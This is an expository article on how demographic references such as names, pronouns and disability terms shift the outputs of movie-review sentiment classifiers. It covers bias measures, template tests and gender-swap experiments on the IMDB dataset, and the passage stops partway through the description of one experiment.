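# Sentiment classifiers and demographic references in movie reviews

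## How sentiment classifiers read movie reviews and how a demographic shift is measured

Sentiment analysis automatically sorts texts by the attitude their writers express. In its simplest form, a program called a sentiment classifier labels a text, such as a film review, as positive or negative. Businesses run these programs on product reviews and customer feedback, and *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) lists hiring platforms and mental health diagnostics as further uses.

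A sentiment classifier's label should depend only on the reviewer's opinion. If a review praises John's performance and an experimenter changes "John" to "Mary" and "he" to "she", the praise is just as warm, so the output should stay the same. In practice, it often changes slightly. Researchers have studied how much it changes and whether the change should be called bias, in a small literature much of which is based on one collection of movie reviews.

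### Score, threshold and label

Most classifiers compute a number before they return a label. In the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through a short review by someone who enjoys a film despite finding it hokey and its writing second-rate. Their toy classifier uses six features of the text: three positive words, two negative words, the presence of "no", three first- or second-person pronouns, the absence of an exclamation mark, and the logarithm of the review's length (4.19). It multiplies each feature by a weight learned in training, then adds the products and a constant of 0.1 to get z = 0.833. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts z to a value between 0 and 1, in this case 0.70.

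The 0.70 is the score, the estimated probability that the review is positive. If the score is above the decision threshold, normally 0.5, the classifier labels the review "positive", and otherwise it labels it "negative".

A demographic word can affect the score like any other word. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "she" had a weight of −0.2 after training because reviews containing it happened to be negative slightly more often. A single "she" would then lower z to 0.633 and the score to 0.65. The size of the drop also depends on the review's starting score. A change of 0.1 in z moves a score of 0.5 by about 0.025, but a score of 0.95 by only about 0.005. The same sensitivity to a word can therefore be visible in the score of a lukewarm review but barely detectable in that of a very positive one.

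### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models

Current classifiers are built by fine-tuning a pretrained language model, often BERT (which Google released in 2018) or one of its relatives, rather than by hand-picking a few features. The pretrained model has already learned the patterns of English from a very large body of text. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, fine-tunes in the usual way, by attaching a small output layer to the pretrained model and training the whole thing on labelled examples. Training was limited to four passes through the data, and one was usually enough. The fine-tuned model still outputs a probability for each class, so the score and the threshold work as they do in the textbook example. Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *BiasFinder*, fine-tuned five such models on movie reviews, and the models got between 89% and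 95% of the labels right.

A prompted model is a large language model that performs the task from written instructions, without further training for it. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) uses a typical prompt, an instruction to classify a movie review as "positive" or "negative" and to output only that word between two tags. Some prompts also include a few solved examples.

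Bias is harder to measure in a prompted model than in a fine-tuned classifier because the prompted model answers with a word instead of a number. As Valdes Gonzalez points out, commercial interfaces typically return only the label, or a substitute for a probability that can't be compared across providers or versions. A shift from 0.58 to 0.52 would be visible in a fine-tuned classifier's output, but not if a prompted model answered "positive" both times. Providers can also change the model behind an interface without any action by the user. An experimenter therefore needs to know the noise floor, which is how much the output changes when nothing demographic has changed, for instance between two runs on the same text.

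Both fine-tuned and prompted models remain in use. Valdes Gonzalez found that fine-tuned models were competitive with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and often beat them, on movie reviews and three other standard datasets, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost or less. In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) also found that fine-tuned models did better on Turkish shopping reviews with a neutral class, though several prompted models came much closer when the only classes were positive and negative. Prompted models did better on a harder task in *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026), where the best two, Gemini-3.5-Flash and GPT-5.2, clearly beat every fine-tuned model at identifying particular emotions, although Gemini was at least 351 times slower per sentence. Since fine-tuned models cost less but prompted models are more flexible, a study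 of only one kind would miss a good part of what people use.

### The IMDB dataset

The standard collection of movie reviews is the Large Movie Review Dataset, which researchers usually call IMDB after the website its reviews come from, the Internet Movie Database. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) built it at Stanford University and described it in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*. They had noticed a weakness in the existing benchmark, a set of 2,000 reviews that Pang and Lee released in 2004. In that set, 1,299 reviews covered a film that had at least one other review, and of the 406 films with more than one review, 249 had only positive or only negative reviews. A program could therefore score well by learning that a character's name appeared in positive reviews, without learning how reviewers express praise.

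Their replacement holds 50,000 labelled reviews, half for training and half for testing, and no film appears in both halves. The labels are based on reviewers' star ratings out of ten. Reviews with a rating of 4 or lower are negative and those with 7 or higher are positive; Maas and colleagues left out the fives and sixes. Half the reviews are positive and half are negative, so random guessing gets about half of them right. No film has more than 30 reviews because, as the documentation of *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0* explains, reviews of the same film tend to have similar ratings. The package also includes 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Each labelled review's file name includes its star rating, so researchers can make finer distinctions than positive or negative. The best system in the original paper reached 88.89% accuracy.

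This collection appeals to researchers who look for bias because its reviews are long, real pieces of writing, whereas earlier tests used sentences patterned on "this person feels angry". The reviews also mention people often, because reviewers can hardly discuss a film without naming its actors and characters and calling them "he" or "she".

Each review's label comes from the star rating its author gave. If an experimenter swaps the hero's gender without changing the opinion expressed, and the classifier's prediction changes, the star rating shows which of the two predictions is wrong. The labels also let experimenters compare error rates between unaltered reviews that mention different groups.

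Two features of the dataset's construction affect what such experiments can find. First, it leaves out reviews rated five or six, whose predicted labels a small change could most easily flip, so label changes are probably rarer on IMDB than they would be across everything people post about films. Second, Maas and colleagues split the data by film, so the same actor can appear in the training half under one title and in the test half under another. A classifier may therefore have learned an association with the actor's name that comes from the quality of the actor's films and has nothing to do with gender or ethnicity.

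### Whom the words refer to

A film review involves at least two people whose demographic group might matter, the person on screen and the reviewer. In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) make a similar distinction for gender in text generally, separating the gender of the person a text is about, the person who wrote it, and the person it addresses.

Testing how a classifier responds to the person written about and testing how it responds to the reviewer require different experiments. Changing "he" to "she" in a sentence about the lead actor tests the first. Whether the classifier misreads reviews by women more often than reviews by men is a question about style and choice of words, and answering it requires knowing who the reviewers were, which the IMDB files do not record. Jentzsch and Turan (2023), who swapped gender words in IMDB reviews, state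 in *Gender Bias in BERT* that their measure concerns the person written about. The same is true when Asyrofi and colleagues replace the names of actors and characters. The author and the person written about can also be the same, as in a *BiasFinder* example that turns "I am an Asian man" into "I am a black woman".

A demographic reference is any word in the text that signals a person's group. In movie reviews it takes several forms:

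- Names, such as Drew Barrymore in a review of *Never Been Kissed*. A name can signal gender, ethnic group and country of origin all at once.
- Pronouns: "he", "him", "his" and "himself", with their female counterparts.
- Gendered nouns, such as "mother", "actress" or the "guy" in "that guy from Blade Runner".
- Nationalities and countries of origin, which a reviewer may state outright ("a Turkish director") or leave a name to suggest.
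- Identity terms that name a religion, a disability, a race or a sexual orientation: "Muslim", "deaf", "Black", "gay".
- Occupations, as when a reviewer mentions that Jennifer Jones plays a doctor.

All the categories except occupation refer to protected attributes, which are characteristics such as gender, race, religion or disability. Unequal treatment based on these is unfair in most people's view and under many laws. Few people would say the same of an occupation such as journalist, but researchers test occupations too because the method is the same.

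A text usually refers to the same person several times, and an experimenter has to change all of these references together. Asyrofi and colleagues give the example of a review that says Jake, "with all his knowledge of the great outdoors", failed to see a danger, and that he then enters a mine shaft. To turn Jake into Julia, the experimenter must also change "his" to "her" and "he" to "she", or the text stops making sense. In a long review with many characters, keeping track of these references is a large part of the work.

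### Measuring the shift

The two versions produced by such an edit form a counterfactual pair, meaning that they are meant to differ only in the demographic reference. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) calls these minimal pairs. The idea is based on a definition of fairness from Kusner and colleagues, which Asyrofi and colleagues adopt. Under this definition, a decision about someone is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. A classifier must therefore give the same output for two texts that differ only in the protected attribute.

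The definition includes the words "meant to" because an edit can change more than the demographic reference. In a review of a film about the first woman to hold some office, changing the heroine into a man also changes the story, and a classifier whose score changes because of the new story is not necessarily unfair.

For a set of N pairs, let s(mᵢ) be the score of the male version of review i and s(fᵢ) the score of the female version. The difference for that review is

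dᵢ = s(mᵢ) − s(fᵢ)

so a positive dᵢ means that the male version got the higher score. Three summary measures follow from it:

signed shift = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

absolute shift = (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |d_N|) / N

flip rate = (number of pairs whose two versions get different labels) / N

Jentzsch and Turan use the first two, calling them "total bias" and "absolute bias". A label flip is a pair whose versions get different labels. Kardkovács and colleagues treat any label flip as evidence that the classifier is biased, and Asyrofi and colleagues call it a "bias-uncovering test case". The same formulas work for any two groups, for example with a Turkish and an American name in place of the male and female versions.

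An invented example with four reviews shows how far the measures can come apart.

| Review | Male version | Female version | Difference | Size of difference | Labels at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.58 | +0.04 | 0.04 | both positive |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.94 | −0.04 | 0.04 | both positive |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | +0.02 | 0.02 | positive / negative |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.02 | 0.02 | both negative |

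The differences add up to 0, so the signed shift is 0. Their absolute values add up to 0.12, and dividing by the four pairs gives an absolute shift of 0.03. One of the four pairs flips, so the flip rate is 25%.

Opposite differences cancel in the signed shift, so this classifier's signed shift shows no effect of gender even though all four scores moved. Jentzsch and Turan therefore report the absolute shift next to it. The absolute shift can never fall below zero, so every source of random variation raises it, and it cannot distinguish a classifier that consistently scores women lower from one whose scores change with any change of wording. If the signed shift is about as large as the absolute shift, nearly all the movement is in one direction. A signed shift near zero beside a sizeable absolute shift means that the scores move in no consistent direction.

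The flip rate is the easiest of the measures to explain, but it depends the most on where scores happen to fall relative to the threshold. Review 3 flips although its score moved by only 0.02, while review 1 moved twice as far and kept its label. If the threshold were 0.6, the same scores would make review 1 flip instead of review 3, and at 0.7 no review would flip. Asyrofi and colleagues compare methods of finding flips by counting them, but a count alone reveals little about how often a classifier goes wrong, because inserting dozens of names into one review yields hundreds of pairs. The number of flips has to be divided by the number of pairs tested. For a prompted model that returns only a label, the flip rate may be the only one of these measures available.

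### What harm a shift could do

Jentzsch and Turan warn that if a classifier gives better scores to reviews about performers and characters of one gender, and a recommendation system relies on those scores, some films will reach fewer viewers, people will lose money, and an existing imbalance in the industry may get worse. This is conjecture, because they measured classifiers' scores but did not test how those scores affect a recommendation system. For the harm to occur, a platform would have to infer opinion from the review text, even though reviewers often give star ratings, and the shifts in score would have to go in the same direction often enough to change which films the system ranks first.

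Summaries of audience opinion are a second possible route. As a hypothetical example, suppose a classifier labels 800 of a film's 1,000 reviews positive. If the same reviews were about a heroine instead of a hero, ten would lose their positive label and four would gain one. The film's approval would drop from 80% to 79.4%. Hardly anyone would notice, but the film could fall a place on a ranked list with close competitors. Opposite shifts cancel in a total like this one, so the direction of the shift matters more than its average size.

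When a program instead acts on one text at a time, for instance to decide which complaint a company answers first, the absolute shift and the flip rate are the better guides. A person whose complaint moves down the queue gains nothing when someone else's moves up. Kardkovács and colleagues add that skewed sentiment scores could reinforce themselves in systems that adapt to their users, though they do not measure this risk.

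Jurafsky and Martin define a representational harm as one caused by a system that demeans a social group, for example by perpetuating negative stereotypes about it. On this view, a classifier that reliably scores a review slightly lower because it mentions a woman is harmful even if no decision depends on the score and no film loses viewers or money. The argument applies to a consistent shift in one direction, and much less clearly to scores that vary in both directions.

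## Tests on short sentences and online comments

The first large-scale tests of sentiment classifiers for demographic bias used sentences of about seven words, far shorter than a film review. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) presented 8,640 of these sentences as the Equity Evaluation Corpus. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* lists the corpus among the earliest datasets of its kind. Later researchers borrowed its design, and Asyrofi and colleagues ran the corpus sentences through classifiers trained on IMDB reviews.

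### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

The corpus has eleven templates. Seven contain a blank for a person and a blank for an emotion word, as in "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]". The other four express no emotion, for example "I saw [person] in the market". Sixty expressions can fill the person blank: twenty first names common among African Americans, twenty common among European Americans (half of each set female, half male), and ten pairs of phrases such as "my daughter" and "my son". Each emotional template takes twenty emotion words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness, and so yields 1,200 sentences, while each neutral template yields 60.

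Kiritchenko and Mohammad could test so many systems because they had access to the entries in SemEval-2018 Task 1, a competition to predict the strength of feeling in tweets. The entrants received the corpus as a second test set, without being told where it came from, and learned its purpose only after the competition. Fifty teams submitted 219 systems, but only 36 predicted sentiment, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a higher score is more positive. The rest predicted how much anger, fear, joy or sadness a tweet expressed.

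To measure the effect of gender, the researchers compared each female phrase with its male counterpart and the average score for female names with the average for male names, which gave 1,584 comparisons per system. For race, they compared only the averages over names, which gave 144. They tested whether each system's signed shift differed from zero. Because they ran 438 tests, they counted a difference as significant only if chance alone would produce it less than about once in 8,760 tries.

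| Task | Gender: no significant difference | Higher for women | Higher for men | Race: no significant difference | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 5 | 22 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Joy | 12 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Anger | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 11 | 12 | 23 | 5 | 29 | 12 |
| Sadness | 12 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 35 | 5 |

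The race results are more uniform than the gender results. Most systems predicted more positive sentiment and more joy for sentences with European American names, and more anger, fear and sadness for those with African American names. For gender, 22 of the 36 sentiment systems scored sentences about women as more positive, while nine scored sentences about men as more positive.

The shifts were small, averaging at most 0.03 in either direction among systems with a significant difference. In the 29 sentiment systems that favoured European American names, the comparisons that favoured those names differed by 0.011 on average. The largest single difference for gender was 0.34. Race differences probably look smaller partly because each one compares averages over twenty names, which reduces the effect of any individual name.

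A significant difference in these tests is consistent but not necessarily large. Twelve of the systems that predicted anger showed no significant gender difference, yet when their scores differed by gender, the average difference was 0.042 in favour of women or 0.043 in favour of men. The corresponding figures for the 21 systems that scored women significantly higher were only 0.019 and 0.014. The twelve systems appeared unbiased because their larger differences in opposite directions cancelled out.

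This also helps explain how gender differences relate to accuracy. In the sentiment task, roughly the ten to fifteen most accurate systems had a narrower spread of gender differences than systems of medium to low accuracy, though some of the least accurate also had a narrow spread. But most of the systems with no significant difference performed poorly on the tweets. A more accurate system's scores vary less at random, so a small, consistent difference is easier to detect.

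Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not have enough information about the teams' resources to find the cause of these differences. One clue came from a simple baseline system that learned only from single words in the competition's training tweets. Like most of the entries, it scored sentences about women as slightly more positive. But it gave very slightly more positive scores to sentences with African American names, while 29 of the 36 systems did the reverse, so the training tweets alone don't easily explain the majority's preference. The pretrained word representations and sentiment word lists that many teams added are a more likely source, although the study didn't test their effects separately.

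### Famous names in real comments

Few people write sentences like "I made Latoya feel irritated". Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, kept the idea of swapping but applied it to comments that people had posted online. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect comments of at most 50 words that contain a pronoun such as "he" or "she". The researchers took 1,000 from each of four sources: Facebook comments on politicians, Facebook comments on other public figures, Reddit, and the forums of Fitocracy, a fitness site. They balanced male and female pronouns.
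2. Pick one pronoun in each comment.
3. Replace it with each name on a list in turn. The list held controversial public figures, whom the researchers identified by how often people edited their Wikipedia pages.
4. Run the classifier on every version and compare the scores.

Nobody has to label the comments, because the test concerns only whether the score moves. Let f(x) be the score of the original comment x and f(xₙ) its score with the name n inserted. Four measures summarise the movement:

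- **Score sensitivity** is the average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all comments. It is the signed shift for a single name.
- **Score deviation** is the standard deviation of a comment's scores across all the names, averaged over the comments.
- **Score range** is a comment's highest score minus its lowest, again averaged over the comments.
- **Label distance** compares the set A of comments that have a given label before the swap with the set B that have it afterwards. It equals 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, averaged over the names.

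Label distance is easy to confuse with the flip rate. Suppose a classifier labels 100 of 1,000 comments toxic before a swap and 100 afterwards, and 80 comments are in both groups. The two groups contain 120 different comments, so the label distance is 1 − 80/120 = 0.33. But only 40 of the 1,000 labels changed, so the flip rate is 4%.

The sentiment model scored comments from −1 to 1. Its average score range was 0.36 on comments about politicians, 0.42 on those about other public figures, and in between on comments from Reddit and Fitocracy. These ranges are about a fifth of the whole scale, but they depend on only the two most extreme names, and adding names can only widen them. The score deviation, between 0.07 and 0.083, is a better guide to the effect of an ordinary name swap. Individual sentences could still move a lot. "I hate Katy Perry" scored −0.10, while "I hate Rihanna" scored −0.60.

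The method assumes that changing a name should not change the score, but Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get different scores, because the names carry much of the meaning. They argue that trends across a whole set of comments still indicate systematic bias. This is harder to accept because they chose controversial people for the strong associations their names were likely to carry. The results show that classifiers treat some famous names worse than others, but they don't establish that classifiers treat women's names worse than men's.

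Actors' names in film reviews raise the same difficulty. A reviewer who writes that a newcomer "is no Meryl Streep" uses the name to express an opinion, and a classifier that ignored who Streep is would miss that opinion. But when a review simply states that Streep plays the mother, her name should not affect the classification.

### Disability terms

Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, tested identity terms for disability on four widely used sentiment tools: VADER, which looks words up in a list and applies rules; TextBlob, a programming library; Google's commercial language service; and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

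The researchers began with Reddit and Twitter posts about disability, to see whether the conversations themselves were negative. They replaced "disability" and "disabled" with other terms and, for comparison, removed such words. The posts without a group term got neutral scores, so the researchers concluded that the topic was not the main reason for the low scores. They then wrote ten templates, such as "I have a [group] friend", and used them to produce 1,920 sentences, 420 of them without a group term. The table below shows how much each kind of term changed the average score on a scale from −1 to 1.

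| Tool | Clinical terms (e.g. "hearing loss") | Everyday terms (e.g. "deaf") | Terms for people without a disability | Common adjectives (e.g. "good", "big") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Google | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| DistilBERT | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

Venkit and colleagues conclude that all four tools are biased against people with disabilities. The evidence is good for VADER, TextBlob and DistilBERT but weak for Google. Google's score fell by 0.05 when the experimenters inserted an ordinary adjective, more than it fell when they inserted either kind of disability term.

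Among single terms, "attention deficit disorder" lowered VADER's score by 0.569 and "depression" by 0.473, while "autistic" and "deaf" hardly changed it. The likely reason is that VADER's word list rates words like "deficit", "disorder" and "depression" as negative wherever they occur, and has no entry for "autistic" or "deaf". None of the clinical terms changed TextBlob's score, but "blind" lowered it by 0.445 and "deaf" by 0.337. Both tools disadvantage disabled people, but the words that lower their scores are almost completely different, so a test with only one or two terms could have missed the bias in either tool.

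DistilBERT's score fell for all ten terms. The size of the drop is unclear because the study's figures conflict. The five clinical terms average −0.33 in its breakdown by term but −0.13 in its summary by group. The sentence around the term also strongly affected the score. With "They are parents of a [group] child", DistilBERT's average score was 0.95 for the terms for people without a disability and −0.94 for the everyday disability terms, a gap of nearly the whole scale. With "My [group] neighbour has a butterfly garden", the averages were 0.98 and 0.87.

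The Hitler and Gandhi objection also applies to some of the clinical terms. Depression makes people suffer, so a sentence about a child with depression arguably reports something sad. A drop in score for "I have a deaf friend" is harder to defend.

### Nationality, age and sexual orientation

Researchers have found shifts for other attributes too, with varying amounts of detail.

In *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) automatically detected people's names in 8,891 English tweets and replaced them with common names from different countries, using 50 random replacements per tweet for each country. They ran the tweets through a popular sentiment classifier and measured the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative". This difference fell by 1.35 percentage points with names from the United States, 1.58 with French names, 2.33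 with Turkish names and 2.70 with Indian names.

American and British names also lowered the score, so part of the fall is not due to nationality. Barriere and Cifuentes think that inserting a random name makes a tweet slightly unnatural, which pushes predictions towards the negative. The difference between countries, about 1.35 points between American and Indian names, might be due to nationality. The classifier also tended to score versions of the same tweet more positively when the name was less surprising to the underlying language model, though the correlation between surprise and positivity was weak, at about −0.14. This suggests that some of the apparent nationality bias is a bias towards names that appear often in the model's training data.

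In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Díaz et al. examined 15 sentiment models and found significant bias in the way many of them treated age-related terms. Changing the training data reduced this bias.

Concern about how classifiers treat sexual orientation goes back at least to *Google’s Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017), a Motherboard news report. Google apologized in response. *TL;DR Queerphobia in Sentiment Analysis* (2023), a summary of a later study that included tools from IBM and Amazon, describes uneven progress. The most common queer identity terms did not receive biased scores, but rarer ones such as "demisexual" did. The models scored "same gender loving" wrongly because they treated "loving" as a sign of sentiment. This resembles VADER's trouble with "attention deficit disorder", though these models are supposed to take context into account.

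### Test sentences written by language models

The main weakness of hand-written templates is their small number. In BTC-SAM, Kardkovács and colleagues had large language models write the test sentences instead. The experimenter supplies only an attribute, such as religion, and the groups to compare, such as Christian, Jewish, Muslim and Sikh. A language model then lists stereotypes about each group, writes sentences based on them, and rewrites each sentence for the other groups. Further prompts reword the sentences, change their grammar and introduce new topics. The researchers used ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, partly because these models seldom refused to write about stereotypes. The ChatGPT version has 5,898 test cases, with sentences averaging 22 words.

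They ran the test on 14 public sentiment models. A model fails a case if two versions of the sentence get different labels or if their scores differ by more than 0.2. This is a lenient standard, since earlier work by one of the team proposed a limit of 0.05. Differences in the Equity Evaluation Corpus results were typically no more than 0.03, which would pass under either limit unless the label changed.

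The next table shows the average share of cases that the 14 models failed, along with their results on three older tests: the Equity Evaluation Corpus, CrowS-Pairs (stereotyped sentences written by crowd workers) and BiasTestGPT (sentences generated by ChatGPT).

| Attribute | Groups compared in BTC-SAM | BTC-SAM | Equity Evaluation Corpus | CrowS-Pairs | BiasTestGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 0.058 | 0.047 | 0.134 | 0.05 |
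| Age | 3 | 0.11 | – | 0.131 | 0.04 |
| Race | 5 | 0.112 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.05 |
| Nationality | 5 | 0.144 | – | 0.112 | – |
| Religion | 4 | 0.17 | – | 0.122 | – |
| Sexual orientation | 4 | 0.172 | – | 0.200 | – |
| Disability | 4 | 0.205 | – | 0.314 | – |

The failure rates in the BTC-SAM column aren't directly comparable across attributes, so the rate for disability, about three and a half times the rate for gender, doesn't show that models treat disability that much more unfairly. A case fails if the classifier's results differ for any two of its versions, and the number of versions depends on the attribute. A gender case has two versions and so one comparison, a religion or disability case with four versions has six, and a race case with five has ten. More comparisons mean more chances to fail, even for a classifier that is equally sensitive to every attribute. This makes the gender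 rate look better than it should, though it can't be the whole explanation, since race has more comparisons than disability but a lower failure rate. The gender rate is also hard to check, because the gender row in the study's breakdown by model averages 11%, which is the summary's figure for race.

The averages also hide wide variation among the 14 models, whose failure rates on the religion cases ranged from 4.3% to 47.7%. Three of the models were made for financial text and one for Spanish. Two others were trained on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, so they are the most similar to an IMDB classifier. They had the lowest failure rates on religion (4.3% and 4.6%) and disability (6.6% and 11.4%). These results don't necessarily mean that film reviews are a fairer source of training data, because both models choose between only two labels. Several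 of the others choose among emotions such as joy, admiration and annoyance, and a change from "admiration" to "joy" counts as a failure.

Language models also write many faulty test cases. The system's automatic filter removed 1,279, or 17.61%, often because the two versions were identical or the sentence never mentioned the group. Two of the researchers then read the remaining cases and removed 635 more. They describe one case in which a model asked for a "straight" person produced a sentence about a strict teacher, and another that invented a Muslim "Friday school" to match the Christian Sunday school.

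Some doubtful cases remained. Kardkovács and colleagues print examples of sentences that exposed bias, one of which compares a blind student who makes "tactile paintings" with an autistic student who makes "vibrant paintings". Only "vibrant" is a word of praise, so a classifier that scores the two sentences differently may be correct. Another example pairs a pastor who enjoys soup at a church during a Ramadan celebration with an imam who enjoys biryani at a mosque. The failure rates therefore include some differences that have little to do with the attribute being tested, and nobody has counted how many.

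### How much the result depends on wording

The same 14 models failed about 5% of the gender cases in one test and 13% in another, so the failure rate depends on the test sentences as well as the classifier. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) examined this dependence by rewording the seven emotional templates of the Equity Evaluation Corpus in 40 ways that kept the meaning roughly the same. One rewording changed "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" to "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". Others only added an exclamation mark. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on sentiment data from the same 2018 competition and repeated the test for gender on each template.

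With the original wording, the classifier scored men significantly higher on six templates and showed no significant difference on the seventh. Thirteen of the 40 rewordings changed that verdict:

| Change in verdict | Rewordings |
|---|---|
| From "men higher" to no significant difference | 9 |
| From no significant difference to "men higher" | 3 |
| From "men higher" to "women higher" | 1 |

An experimenter who had chosen a different phrasing would have reached a different conclusion about a third of the time. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on one or two templates. But men still scored significantly higher in 28 of the 40 rewordings, and women scored higher in only one, so the direction was fairly stable across the full set of templates. Most of the changes were between significant and nonsignificant differences, which can be very close to each other.

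Which gender scores higher varies more from one classifier to the next. Most of the sentiment systems that Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested on these templates scored sentences about women higher, while the RoBERTa classifier mostly scored sentences about men higher.

*The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022), which covered fewer tasks but more models and more varied changes to the test sets, had consistent findings. In an example from BTC-SAM, one of the 14 models treated "he" and "she" alike in a sentence about someone immersed in coding who solved complex problems "with ease", but differently when the sentence was reworded to begin "Immersed in coding" and use "effortlessly". Kardkovács and colleagues found an average of about 51 cases per model in which a change of vocabulary revealed a difference that the original sentence had not, and about 8 in which a change of grammar did. The first figure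 overstates the effect of paraphrase, because they asked for half of the vocabulary changes to reverse the sentiment, for example by turning a competitive person into one who "wasn't competitive at all". With a fixed limit of 0.2, a rewording can also create a failure by moving a difference from 0.19 to 0.21.

One remedy is to use so many sentences that no single phrasing matters much. For *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) had GPT-5.1 write roughly 1,000 templates for each of their tasks. One task was to judge the sentiment of a sentence towards a politician, country or company. They inserted names into these templates and into real sentences from news articles, tweets and other sources, then compared how 16 language models treated each name. For Llama-3-70B, the reported correlations between results on the artificial and real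 sentences range from 0.74 to 0.98.

These correlations are the best evidence so far that artificial sentences can stand in for natural ones, but a high correlation means only that the same names score higher in both kinds of text. The size of the advantage could still differ. GPT-5.1 had also rewritten real sentences that contained clues such as gender or place, which made them less natural. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that their scores remain sensitive to small changes in phrasing.

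### What short sentences can show about long reviews

A template test can show that a classifier has learned an association with a word. If "deaf" lowers the scores of many sentences in which nothing else has changed, the classifier has learned an association that it will also apply to film reviews. The size of the effect in reviews is much harder to infer from the test.

Short sentences probably exaggerate the effect of demographic references in one respect, because they contain little other evidence of opinion. In the Equity Evaluation Corpus, gender differences in predicted sentiment were somewhat larger on the neutral sentences (0.025 on average where women scored higher, 0.017 where men did) than on the whole corpus (0.020 and 0.014). DistilBERT's large gap on the sentence about parents shrank to 0.09 on "The dinner with my [group] sibling was [event word]", which contains an explicit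 judgement. Prabhakaran and colleagues found a similar pattern in their toxicity model, whose scores changed less when the original comment was clearly toxic (a correlation of −0.48). A 200-word film review usually contains many judgements, so one pronoun should affect its score less.

Reviews usually contain more than one pronoun. Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that their differences come from changing a single word or phrase, and that longer texts with several gendered words could show a bigger effect. However, a change in z, the input to the sigmoid function, moves the score less when the score is already close to 0 or 1. A calculation with invented weights shows how these two tendencies can offset each other. Suppose each "she" in place of "he" lowers z by 0.05. In a neutral sentence with z = 0, one such change lowers the score from 0.500 to 0.488. In a strongly positive review with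 z = 3, five changes lower z to 2.75 and the score from 0.953 to 0.940. The drops are almost equal, at about 0.012 and 0.013. Fine-tuned models don't simply add up words, so the calculation can't predict what happens in a real review. Elbouanani and colleagues also leave open whether more context weakens or strengthens the biases they measured.

Neutral templates pose a further problem for film-review classifiers with only two labels. "I saw my sister in the market" is neither positive nor negative, but the classifier must label it as one or the other, and the training data probably contained few sentences like it. If changing the person mentioned flips the label, the flip cannot count as an error, because neither label is right and the Equity Evaluation Corpus has no reference scores to check against.

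## Swapping gender words in whole IMDB reviews

Whole reviews avoid the problem with neutral test sentences, because each one expresses an opinion and comes with its author's star rating. In an experiment first presented at a workshop in July 2022, Jentzsch and Turan made two versions of each of the 25,000 test reviews in IMDB, one with only male gender words and one with only female ones, and compared the classifiers' scores for the two. They concluded that almost every classifier they tested was biased, that the bias came from the pretrained models and not from the movie reviews, and that larger models were more biased. The first conclusion holds only in a narrow statistical sense, and their own figures only partly support the other two.

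### The rewritten reviews

Suppose a review calls the hero "he" and his wife "she". The male version uses "he" for both, and the female version uses "she" for both, so neither version necessarily matches the original. Jentzsch and Turan left names unchanged and removed all punctuation and capital letters.

They used three lists to decide which words to change:

| Word list | Pairs | Contents | Reviews whose score typically changed |
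|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 5 | "he", "she", "his", "her", "him", "hers" | 16,300 (65%) |
| Short list | 17 | mostly unambiguous words, modelled on lists from earlier bias tests | 18,300 (73%) |
| Full list | 341 | every gender-specific word they could find, from "man" to "anchorman" | 20,750 (83%) |

(The counts in the last column assume that two column headings in the published appendix have changed places. Otherwise they don't fit the averages printed beside them.)

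Many words on the full list have no exact counterpart, so the researchers chose the closest word, such as "gal" for "guy" and "masculism" for "feminism". They changed "lesbian" to "gay" in the male version but kept "gay" in the female version, since it can describe women too.

The classifiers came from seven pretrained models: DistilBERT, and a "base" and a "large" version each of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT). Jentzsch and Turan fine-tuned each model on three kinds of training data:

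- **Unchanged:** the original 25,000 training reviews, apart from the removal of punctuation and capitals.
- **Stripped:** the same reviews with every word on one of the lists deleted.
- **Balanced:** a male and a female version of every review, both with the original label, which doubles the training set to 50,000.

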